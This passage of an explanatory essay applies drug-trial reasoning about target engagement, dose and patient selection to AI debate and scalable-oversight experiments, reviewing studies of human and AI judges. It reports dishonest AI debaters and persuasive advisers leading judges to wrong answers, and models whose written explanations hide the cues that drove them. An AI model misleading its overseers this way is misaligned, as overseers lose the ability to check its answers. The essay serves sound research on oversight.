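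Attention training for anxiety shows why this check might help. Anxious people tend to notice threats quickly, and the training uses computer tasks to shift their attention away from threatening words or faces. Trials have had mixed results. Clarke, Notebaert and MacLeod (2014), in *Absence of Evidence or Evidence of Absence*, argued that several of the null trials had failed to change attention, so they could not show whether changing attention reduces anxiety. This is a strong argument about those null trials but weaker evidence that the training works, because people whose attention changed may have differed from the others in ways that also made them less anxious.

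A related NIMH programme applied the approach to drugs. Krystal, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2020) gave 89 people who had lost the ability to feel pleasure either a placebo or a drug now called aticaprant. The drug increased activity in a reward-related part of the brain, as intended. Johnson & Johnson then took it into phase III for depression, but ended that programme in 2025 because the drug was not effective enough. Like verubecestat, aticaprant engaged its target without helping patients enough.

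Critics of the policy included the psychiatrist John Markowitz, who argued in the New York Times in 2016 that NIMH's emphasis on neuroscience was squeezing out research on treatments that could help patients sooner. A funder that insists on a known target may also reject a therapy that works for reasons nobody has identified. In a 2007 review, the psychologist Alan Kazdin concluded that researchers could not yet explain how even well-studied psychotherapies produce change.

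Requiring the measurement would make more sense for oversight research than making funding depend on passing it. A team that records whether judges checked an argument can better interpret a null result, even if the protocol turns out to help in some other way.

### A chain for debate

Debate is supposed to help because an opponent exposes a flaw in a false argument and the judge recognises it. The table illustrates the five links in this chain with the earlier question about a patient who tests positive for a rare disease. The decisive point in that question is that there are about 20 false alarms for every true case.

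| Link | In the example | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A debater states the decisive flaw | The honest debater gives the count of false alarms | Someone who knows the answer marks where it appears in the transcript |
| The judge reads it | The judge notices the count | The judge restates the debater's main point afterwards |
| The judge checks it | She works out 4 per cent of about 500 | A log of calculations, searches and passages opened |
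| The judge changes her belief on that point | She now thinks most positive results are false alarms | Her estimate of the share of false alarms, before and after |
| The judge changes her verdict | She switches from "ill" to "healthy" | Her probability for each answer, before and after |

Counting how many debates get past each link can show where the protocol breaks down. Suppose judges working alone get 40 out of 100 questions wrong. In the debates on those 40 questions, the honest debater states the flaw in 36. The judges can restate it in 32, but they check it in only 10, change their belief in 9, and change their verdict in 8. If the later links held at the same rates, training the debaters to always state the flaw would raise the number of corrected verdicts only from 8 to about 9, while getting the judges to check every flaw they could restate would raise it to about 26. The second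 figure is probably too high, because judges who check without being told to may also be more willing to change their minds.

Researchers also need to track the questions that judges would have got right without the debate. If debate corrects 8 wrong verdicts but talks judges out of 8 right ones, accuracy is the same as if the judges had ignored the debate. Benefit and harm may also have cancelled out with verubecestat. This is much easier to test in an oversight experiment, because researchers can compare verdicts question by question and identify which false arguments misled the judges.

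Some of these measurements could alter what they measure. A judge who knows she will have to restate each argument is likely to read more carefully. One solution is to collect the detailed measurements from only some of the judges, as the verubecestat researchers did with patients' spinal fluid. Unlike the verubecestat researchers, oversight researchers should pick the subgroup at random, so that they can compare its accuracy with the other judges'. If the subgroup does better, the questions may be helping its members judge more accurately.

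Part of this has already been done with human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had judges state their probability for each answer as the debate went on, which records changes at the last link of the chain. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues (2025) covered more of the chain, although it tested a list of research questions instead of a debate. The experts' ratings of those questions showed that the first link was often weak, and participants moved in the wrong direction at the last link, growing more confident in wrong answers. Those measurements make the null result much more informative than it would be with the accuracy scores alone.

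Carro and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped human judges but few of the AI judges, a result that is a good candidate for the same analysis. The two kinds of judge could differ at any link after the first. An AI judge might overlook the flaw, fail to verify it, or accept it and still keep its original verdict, and each problem would call for a different remedy.

Checking whether an AI judge's written reasoning mentions the flaw has the same weakness as measuring a cancer drug in blood cells, because the reasoning is convenient to sample but may not be where the decision happens. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, changed models' answers by adding misleading cues to the prompt, such as arranging the examples so that the correct option was always "A". The models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

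A better test is to remove the target. Blagg and Workman describe the cancer drug OTS167, which was meant to work by blocking a protein called MELK. When researchers deleted the gene for MELK from cancer cells, the drug still worked on them, so it must have been acting through something else. Oversight researchers could delete the decisive rebuttal from debate transcripts and show the shortened versions to the same AI judge. If the judge still reaches the right verdict just as often, the rebuttal was not what helped. The judge may have already known the answer or picked up on something else, such as an evasive tone in the dishonest debater. As with the PARP tests, the researchers would need a comparison, such as deleting an unimportant passage of the same length.

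The analogy with drugs weakens towards the end of the chain. A drug can bind to its target whether or not the patient recovers, but a judge who accepts that most positive results are false alarms has almost answered the question already. Evidence from the fourth link will therefore tend to agree with the final result, so it adds less than evidence that the judge read and checked the argument.

### Ought's factored cognition experiments

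Earlier work by Ought, a non-profit research organisation, examined the checking link on its own. Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces and giving each to someone who sees little of the rest. If this works, people could supervise an AI system's long argument without anyone understanding all of it.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step was sound without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some of the bad arguments by noticing implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

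This disappointing result is more useful than a low overall score because it locates the weakness in the judgement of individual steps. The design guaranteed that each participant received a step to evaluate, so delivery was not the main problem. Small errors in judging steps add up quickly. If people judge each step correctly 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will judge all five steps of an argument correctly only 44 per cent of the time (0.85^5).

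The experiment could not show whether factored cognition works in general. Ought suggested trying larger arguments, more kinds of evidence and different instructions for participants. The judges in this experiment were also people, whereas many recent oversight experiments use AI models, which can easily rate the same step many times. Repeating the ratings would reduce random disagreement but would not help with a step that the model consistently misjudges.

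### Whether a strong model copies its supervisor's errors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) developed another early engagement measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a strong model on answers from a weaker model, which stood in for the human supervisors of a future system. They hoped this would bring out abilities the strong model already had, but the strong model could instead learn to imitate the weaker one, including its mistakes.

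Their main score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

*share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)*

The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's answers, and the ceiling is the same model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 70 per cent, the student scores 76 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 30 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

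The score alone doesn't explain why the student fell short, so the researchers also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor, and looked separately at questions the supervisor got right and wrong. An invented example shows why the split matters. Two students each answer 100 two-option questions, and the supervisor is right on 70 of them.

| | Agrees when the supervisor is right (of 70) | Agrees when the supervisor is wrong (of 30) | Student's accuracy |
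|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 66 | 20 | 76% |
| Student B | 60 | 14 | 76% |

Student A copied two-thirds of its supervisor's errors, so its main problem is imitation. Student B copied fewer errors but got 10 questions wrong that its supervisor got right, which suggests that it has not fully learned the task. A method that discourages imitation would be a sensible next step for A but might do little for B.

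Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded them for matching its answers. On language tasks, they also tried training the student to trust its own confident answers. This method raised accuracy and reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong. The intermediate measure (agreement with the supervisor's errors) and the outcome (accuracy) improved together, as verubecestat's developers had hoped theirs would.

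The 2023 models are now far behind the frontier, so their rates of copying may not hold for current systems. The measurement is still useful, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models often agree by being right. On two-option questions, two models with independent errors will agree 52 per cent of the time if each is 60 per cent accurate, and 82 per cent if each is 90 per cent accurate. The paper therefore adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

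AI judges gave higher scores to models that, by this measure, made mistakes similar to their own. Strong models also gained more from weak supervision when they and their supervisors knew different things. Across the models studied, mistakes became more alike as capability increased.

In debate, an AI judge that shares a debater's misconception can check a false step carefully and still approve it, and the log would show only that the check was done. Researchers can detect this problem by giving the judge and the debaters the same questions separately before the debate and recording which ones they get wrong in the same way. If debate fails mostly on those questions, a judge from a different model family would be a better next test than a longer debate.

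## Checking the dose

A longer debate gives a judge more help, so a debate's length is comparable to a drug's dose. If a short debate changes nothing, debate may be useless, or the judge may have needed a longer one. Drug developers separate the equivalent explanations for a drug's failure by giving different groups of patients different doses.

### What several doses can show

A dose-response curve shows how a drug's effect changes with the dose. For many drugs, the effect grows quickly at first and then levels off, as in this common formula:

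*effect = maximum effect × dose ÷ (dose + half-effect dose)*

The half-effect dose is the dose that produces half the maximum effect. Suppose two painkillers follow this formula. Drug A can reduce pain by up to 10 points and has a half-effect dose of 90 mg. Drug B can reduce pain by at most 1.25 points, but its half-effect dose is only 2.5 mg.

| Dose | Pain reduction, drug A | Pain reduction, drug B |
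|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 mg | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 90 mg | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 270 mg | 7.5 | 1.2 |

At 10 mg, both drugs would reduce pain by one point, so a small trial that tested only that dose would probably report a null result for each. The developer should raise the dose of drug A and abandon drug B, but can't tell the two drugs apart from these results. Adding a group on 90 mg would show the difference.

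Drug regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States explained in a 1994 guideline, ICH E4, that a trial of one dose against placebo can test whether that dose works but can't show how the effect depends on the dose. They favoured trials that randomly assign patients to placebo or one of at least two fixed doses. Without the placebo group, researchers couldn't tell whether three doses with similar results all worked or were all useless.

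ICH E4 also warns about trials in which doctors raise the dose for patients who aren't improving. The patients who respond worst end up on the highest doses, so a useful drug can appear to stop working, or even to do harm, as the dose rises.

Oversight experiments have the same problem when people choose how much help to get. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants decided how long to talk to the AI assistant. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had taken more than one turn. They suggest that participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answer on the rest. But participants probably talked longer about the questions they found hardest, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra conversation helped. Researchers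 would need to assign the number of turns at random to find out whether it did.

### The dose given and the dose that arrives

Testing several doses doesn't help if almost none of the drug reaches its target. Myriad Genetics developed tarenflurbil for Alzheimer's disease. Unlike verubecestat, it acted on the second of the two enzymes that produce amyloid-beta, and Myriad hoped it would reduce production of the form most likely to clump.

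The company tried two doses in 210 patients in phase II. Neither clearly helped patients overall, but people with mild disease seemed to manage daily activities better on the higher dose. Phase III tested that dose, 800 mg twice a day, against placebo in 1,684 people with mild disease. Robert Green and colleagues reported in 2009 that both groups had declined about equally after 18 months.

The dose was high, but little of the drug got into the brain. Its concentration in spinal fluid was about 1 per cent of that in blood and far below the level that had reduced amyloid-beta in cell experiments. An earlier three-week study in healthy older people had found no clear fall in amyloid-beta in their spinal fluid. The phase III failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind the drug.

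More dose groups might not have revealed the problem. If only 1 per cent of drug A reached its target, 270 mg would reduce pain by 0.3 points instead of 7.5, and all four doses in the table would look ineffective. A flat dose-response curve is evidence against a drug only if enough of it reached the target at the higher doses.

In a debate, the dose is the debaters' arguments, and the judge may take in only part of it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave crowd workers an argument for each of two answers and later asked how they had used the arguments. Of the 91 who replied, 51 said they had used them, while 21 missed much of the dose because they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as seemingly misleading. But workers who reported reading the arguments were not significantly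 more accurate than those who ignored them, so poor delivery probably doesn't fully explain the null result.

### Ways to raise the dose of debate

Researchers can give a judge more debate in at least four ways:

- more turns, so that the debaters can answer each other;
- more skilled debaters, through better models, training or selection of the best arguments;
- more time for the judge to read and check;
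- more evidence, such as longer quotations or access to the original source.

A drug's dose can be measured in milligrams in every trial, but changes such as extra debate turns and more reading time have no common unit. Changing one also often changes others. An extra turn gives the judge more words to read and usually more evidence, so a benefit from longer debates could come from the extra turns, the added words or the added evidence.

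How much one change helps can also depend on another. Extra turns help little if the debaters have nothing new to add. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that 35 per cent of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters.

Even debater skill has no fixed scale. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters read a story and argued about it before judges who saw only the arguments and quotations. The researchers strengthened a debater by having it write several drafts of each argument and having another model pick the most persuasive. They then rated the debaters on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

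With AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts had a rating of 141, a version of Claude 2.1 had 79, and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60. With human judges, Claude and GPT-3.5 led to similar accuracy despite the 139 points between them, and both led to lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo, which was only 62 points above Claude. The human experiments used different sets of questions, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, a team that measures debater skill with AI judges may not know how large a dose it is giving to people.

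### When more persuasion does harm

Toxicity limits the dose of a drug because, beyond some point, a higher dose adds more harm than benefit. Persuasion can also do harm, since a skilled adviser can make a false answer sound convincing.

Khan and colleagues found that judges in consultancy became less accurate as the AI advisers became more persuasive, because choosing the best drafts helped the advisers more when they were defending wrong answers. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers but poor at arguing for wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

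Michael and colleagues saw a similar contrast between human and AI advisers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 60 per cent of the time when a human did.

The harm from consultancy is sometimes small. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment on claims about COVID-19, human judges' accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy and rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate.

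In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so the result depends on which side gains more. The Elo formula makes this precise:

*chance that the judge picks the right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))*

When copies of the same model debate each other, the gap is the model's rating when it defends right answers minus its rating when it defends wrong ones. If the ratings are 100 and 0, the gap is 100 points and the judge is right 64 per cent of the time. If training raises the ratings to 300 and 100, the gap doubles and accuracy rises to 76 per cent. If training instead raises them to 300 and 250, the model is more persuasive on both sides, but the gap shrinks to 50 points and accuracy falls to 57 per cent.

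Khan and colleagues found that the gap grew as the debaters became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters raised accuracy, but by less. These results are good evidence for debate over the range of skill the two teams tested, but weaker evidence about far more persuasive debaters, just as showing that a drug is safe at 100 mg doesn't show that it is safe at 1,000 mg.

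One reason for caution is that the AI debaters tended to concede when they had to defend wrong answers, which a model trained to win might not do. Michael and colleagues also warn that a dishonest debater may have effective strategies that their human debaters never found. Arguments can also persuade for reasons unrelated to truth. AI judges rated arguments more highly when Khan and colleagues let debaters write longer ones, so the researchers had to limit the length.

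The safe dose may also depend on the judge. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, accuracy fell significantly when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate in debates of up to six rounds. A team that tested only long debates with the weaker judge might conclude that debate fails, when the debates were just too long for that judge.

### Four reading-comprehension experiments

Between 2022 and 2024, four experiments tested debate on questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. Judges chose between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The first two experiments found no benefit from debate, but the next two found one. The debates also became longer, so one possible explanation is that the early experiments gave too low a dose.

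In the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the answers and choose short supporting quotations. Each writer argued one side without seeing the other side's argument. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words and any arguments or quotations that came with it.

The researchers compared three levels of help on three groups of questions, each using a different method to select the wrong answer. Workers with only the story scored between 62.5 and 70.2 per cent, depending on the group. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72.3 and 74.0 per cent. Adding the arguments as well brought no further gain, with scores between 67.7 and 71.7 per cent.

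Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that debate might need an exchange of arguments, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) they added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. They also replaced the crowd workers with 16 freelancers, the better half of a group of 32, and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges, who could decline to answer, were right 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8 per cent with only the story and quotations. When they had stronger reasons to decline if unsure, the figures were 64.7 and 66.7 per cent. The arguments had no statistically significant effect.

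Poor writing probably does not explain this second null result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. In the same sample, at least 85 per cent of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked.

Michael and colleagues then recruited 19 people, including 12 members of a university debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations from the story, could ask questions, and decided when to stop. They were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers ran the consultancies later in the project, with a somewhat different mix of people. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers and debaters, debate showed no benefit. Judges were right in 78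 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies.

Khan and colleagues, however, found a benefit with AI debaters. Their 21 human judges, selected from 30, made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Accuracy was 88 per cent with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the answers scored 60 per cent, but on a separate set of 24 questions.

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
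|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters; GPT-4 in a separate test | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average between humans | 3 |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same pool as the debaters | 21 selected annotators |
| Judge's time | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | No fixed limit, but a small penalty for each extra round | Four weeks for 47 questions |
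| Access to the story | Whole story | Whole story | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes | In one of two versions |
| Comparison | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy, and no help |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy without debate | 72–74% | 75% | 74% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |

All seven features of the setup changed between the two-turn study and the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Any one of these changes, or any combination, could explain why the later experiment found a benefit and the earlier one did not. Switching the comparison to consultancy might have been enough on its own, because half of the advisers in a consultancy defend wrong answers. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

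### Which change mattered?

Michael and colleagues suggest three differences that may explain why their debates helped. The debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story. Comparisons within a single experiment are better for testing these suggestions because fewer things change at once.

The number of rounds is probably not the main explanation. In the two-turn study, the same people gave a verdict before and after seeing the counter-arguments, and their accuracy went from 72.8 to 72.2 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because people may stick to their first verdict. But Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*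 (2024) found that AI models trained to debate led judges to the right answer as often in one turn as in two.

Michael and colleagues report that judges had stopped after a single round in 25 per cent of the human debates they got wrong. This seems to favour longer debates, but the figure covers only mistakes. If judges also stopped after one round in 25 per cent of the debates they got right, stopping early would not explain the errors.

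Letting the judge ask questions doesn't seem crucial either. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could take part in the debate. This surprised the researchers, because questions should help judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

Debater skill probably matters, but it can't fully explain why the two projects got opposite results. In the debates that human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had often chosen poor quotations, even when the story contained one that would have settled the question. Poor use of evidence contributed to 67 per cent of these errors, so better debaters could still raise accuracy. But debate also beat consultancy in an early trial by the same team, which used a 32,000-token version of GPT-4, as Michael and colleagues had, and did not select among drafts. Since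 the models were similar, something else must have differed, such as the instructions to the model, the judges or the questions, and chance could also have played a part.

Judge time is harder to assess. In a pilot for the one-turn study, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference to judges who saw the arguments. But an ordinary reader would need about 20 minutes for a 5,000-word story, so the pilot covered only a small part of the possible range. This is like a drug trial that compares 5, 7.5 and 10 mg when the useful dose might be 100 mg.

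Access to evidence is the most promising explanation. In the one-turn study, quotations helped judges who already had the story, and arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges who could not see the story. These judges did best with quotations alone, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Much of the benefit that researchers attributed to debate may therefore have come from the quotations. The first two experiments gave the comparison group the same quotations, so any benefit from the quotations could not appear as a benefit of debate.

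Debaters would still be needed, because someone has to find the right passage in a long story, and an opponent has a strong incentive to find the one that disproves a false claim. But a team that trained its debaters to write more eloquently might be improving the wrong thing.

### Varying the ingredients separately

A factorial experiment could separate these explanations. It varies several factors at once and randomly assigns judges to every combination, so researchers can estimate the effect of each factor and see whether it depends on the others. For the reading-comprehension debates, four factors would cover the main possibilities:

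| Factor | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Quotations only | The same quotations with the arguments |
| Debater skill | First draft | Best of 16 drafts |
| Rounds | 1 | 3 |
| Access to the story | None | Whole story |

The design has 16 combinations (2^4), which would all use the same questions, time limit and pool of judges. No judge should see the same question twice, and each judge should see a mixture of combinations, so that a few unusually good judges don't raise the results of just one combination.

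Testing four factors doesn't require four times as many judgements, because every judgement provides information about every factor. If the arguments raise accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent, an experiment with about 500 judgements, half with arguments and half without, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. The same judgements would give equally precise estimates of the overall effects of debater skill and the number of rounds.

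The more important question is when the arguments help. If they raise accuracy by 12 points when the story is hidden and by 2 points when it is available, the early null results would make sense. Detecting that ten-point difference between two gains takes about four times as many judgements as detecting a single ten-point gain, or roughly 2,000. That is large but feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project. The experiment would actually need somewhat more than 2,000, because judgements by the same person or on the same question are not fully independent.

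If the arguments helped only when they came from the stronger debaters, the earlier debates were probably underdosed, and the team should try even better ones. If the quotations worked equally well without the arguments, the team should focus on finding evidence. If the arguments made no difference in any combination, even though the judges had read and checked them, the null result would be much stronger evidence against debate on this kind of question than either of the 2022 studies.

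An experiment that compares only the extremes of debater skill could miss changes in between, since accuracy might rise with moderate skill and then fall as dishonest debaters become too convincing. A follow-up should include at least three skill levels, with the strongest available debaters at the top. AI judges could screen many combinations cheaply, but human judges should repeat the most important ones because a dose that works for an AI judge may be wrong for a person.

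## Checking who and what was tested

A drug can reach its target at the right dose and still look useless because most patients in the trial could not have responded to it. An oversight protocol may likewise help only some judges, or only on some questions. A team that averages its results over all judges and questions may then miss a real benefit.

### How a mixed trial dilutes an effect

When a drug helps some patients and does nothing for the others, its average effect depends on how many respond:

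*average effect = share of responders × effect among responders*

If a drug lengthens life by ten months in one patient in ten and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is one month (0.1 × 10), which many trials would be too small to detect.

Li and colleagues describe a phase II trial that gave two immunotherapy drugs, nivolumab and ipilimumab, to people whose cancer had spread from an unknown place in the body. Only 16 per cent responded, and the trial missed its goal. But 60 per cent of the patients whose tumours had many mutations responded, compared with 7.7 per cent of those whose tumours had few. The overall rate of 16 per cent implies that only about one patient in six had a highly mutated tumour.

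If the drug makes the other patients worse, the average can fall to zero even though the drug has a large effect on everyone.

### Gefitinib

Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a receptor that promotes cell growth. The ISEL trial compared it with a placebo in people with advanced lung cancer who had already had chemotherapy, without selecting them by tumour genetics. Patients on gefitinib did not live significantly longer. Gefitinib did seem to extend survival among people who had never smoked and people of Asian origin. By then researchers had found that EGFR mutations make some lung tumours unusually sensitive to gefitinib, and these mutations are more common in those two groups.

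A later trial, IPASS, compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in East Asian patients who had lung adenocarcinoma and had smoked little or never. Among patients whose tumours had an EGFR mutation, gefitinib roughly halved the rate at which the cancer progressed, compared with chemotherapy. Among patients without a mutation, the rate was more than twice as high on gefitinib as on chemotherapy. The researchers had mutation results for only about a third of the patients, but the two effects were so large and different that chance is very unlikely to explain them.

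ISEL's result was a fair estimate of gefitinib's effect on the average patient it enrolled, but a poor guide to whether blocking EGFR could treat lung cancer. In IPASS, patients without the mutation did worse on gefitinib than they would have on chemotherapy, but that doesn't mean gefitinib made their cancer grow faster than no treatment would have. A drug can appear to harm a subgroup simply because the comparison group received something that works.

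### Enrolling the likely responders

Developers can avoid dilution by enrolling only patients who are likely to respond, a practice called enrichment. In some Alzheimer's trials, for instance, they confirm that patients have amyloid in the brain before enrolling them.

The savings can be large because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. If only one patient in five can respond, the average effect is a fifth as large, so a mixed trial needs about 25 times as many patients as an enriched one, or about 2,500 instead of 100. The enriched trial would have to screen about 500 people to find its 100, but screening is usually far cheaper than treatment.

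Enrichment works only if the developer has a good marker for who will respond. Several immunotherapy drugs stop the protein PD-L1 from binding its receptor, so developers have used the amount of PD-L1 in a tumour to select patients. Li and colleagues describe CheckMate 026, a lung cancer trial of nivolumab that analysed patients with PD-L1 on at least 5 per cent of their tumour cells. Their cancer progressed after 4.2 months on nivolumab, compared with 5.9 months on chemotherapy. In another lung cancer trial, avelumab did not significantly lengthen survival among patients with PD-L1 on at least 1 per cent of their tumour cells, but a later analysis found that the drug nearly doubled two-year survival among those with at least 50 per cent. Perhaps the original cut-offs were too low, although a cut-off chosen after seeing the results tends to look better than it is.

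A success in selected patients doesn't prove that the selection caused it. Pembrolizumab alone failed to lengthen survival in triple-negative breast cancer. In a later trial, KEYNOTE-355, it delayed progression from 5.6 to 9.7 months in patients with high PD-L1. Li and colleagues present this as an improved design, but the later trial also combined pembrolizumab with chemotherapy, which may explain part of the improvement.

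### Two populations in one experiment

A drug trial samples patients, whereas an oversight experiment samples both judges and questions, so the effect can be diluted twice. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 20 points, but only for the half of judges who can follow it and only on a quarter of the questions. The average gain is then 2.5 points (0.5 × 0.25 × 20).

Kenton and colleagues varied both the judges and the tasks in a 2024 experiment. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks had an article hidden from the judge, and the other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images. The four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all are now far behind the best models. The table compares each judge's results after a debate with its results when answering directly, without the article.

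| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No hidden article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse on text questions; no clear difference on questions with images (p = 0.11) |

Averaging the last column would combine gains with losses. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The case for excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro is stronger than the case for excluding Gemma 7B, because anyone could have made it before seeing the results. Unless the team has separate evidence that a judge can't follow debates, excluding it because debate didn't help is like excluding patients from a drug trial because they didn't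 respond to the drug.

The transcripts provide some evidence of this kind. The team examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates on logic puzzles, the judge made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. In 6 of the 12 on common misconceptions, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question. Fixing the logical errors requires a better judge, but the ambiguous questions should have been left out of the experiment.

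Questions also differ in whether the AI system would have answered them correctly. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Compared with judges in open consultancy, judges in these debates were much better at rejecting that answer when it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. On the text tasks with no hidden article, the model chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. If debate raised accuracy by 21 points on the 16 per cent of questions the model got wrong and lowered it by 4 points on the rest, overall accuracy would not change. For safety, catching more wrong answers may justify rejecting more right ones, but an experiment that reported only overall accuracy would show a null result.

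### How far apart the judge and the debaters are

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of judge strengths in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had many models play both judge and debater, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena score, a rough measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

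More capable models were better judges on questions about common misconceptions, but they were no better at winning as debaters. Two of the other three question sets showed a similar pattern. The remaining set had yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and ability made little difference there in either role.

The researchers used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was 400 Elo points less capable than the system it oversaw. With a gap that large, the stronger player would be expected to win about ten games in eleven. For debate, the estimate was 51.7 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. The estimate allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one.

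This figure comes from a model of the data, and Chatbot Arena scores reflect both how capable a system is and which answers people like. Even so, an experiment with a very large gap might produce a null result when a smaller gap would have shown a benefit.

Dismissing a null result as a test on the wrong judges would be too generous if the gap between debaters and judges was large. Gefitinib is useful even though it helps only some lung cancer patients, because doctors can treat the others with something else. But a form of debate that works only when the gap is small would fail when the gap is large, which is when people most need it.

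### People and AI models as judges

People are hard to place on a scale of model ability. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people and compared them with AI judges. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the AI judges were weaker models.

The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers used this choice to classify the person's starting belief as true or false. They randomly removed some responses where one group was too large. The person then chose between two specific claims, such as competing accounts of US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a three-round debate about those claims, they chose and rated again.

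The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent mentioned earlier (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) came from the main debate experiment, which had 92 participants. Nineteen people switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and four switched the other way. In a separate consultancy experiment with 80 people, the figure fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The rates at which people switched answers are good evidence that the debates helped them tell the claims apart. After a debate, 35 per cent of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 11 per cent of those who had been right. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen even if people had simply guessed again, but then both groups should have switched about equally often. After consultancy, the rates were 41 and 44 per cent, as one would expect if people followed the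 adviser whether or not it was right.

The true gain is probably smaller than 16 points. Another 232 people, in two experiments, read debates and answered again before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one experiment and 3.8 in the other, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Across all three groups, the gain was about 10 points.

The comparison with AI judges is less reliable. The table shows results for the main human group and for the five commercial models when the researchers gave them no starting belief. Each model judged about 100 debates twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

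| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
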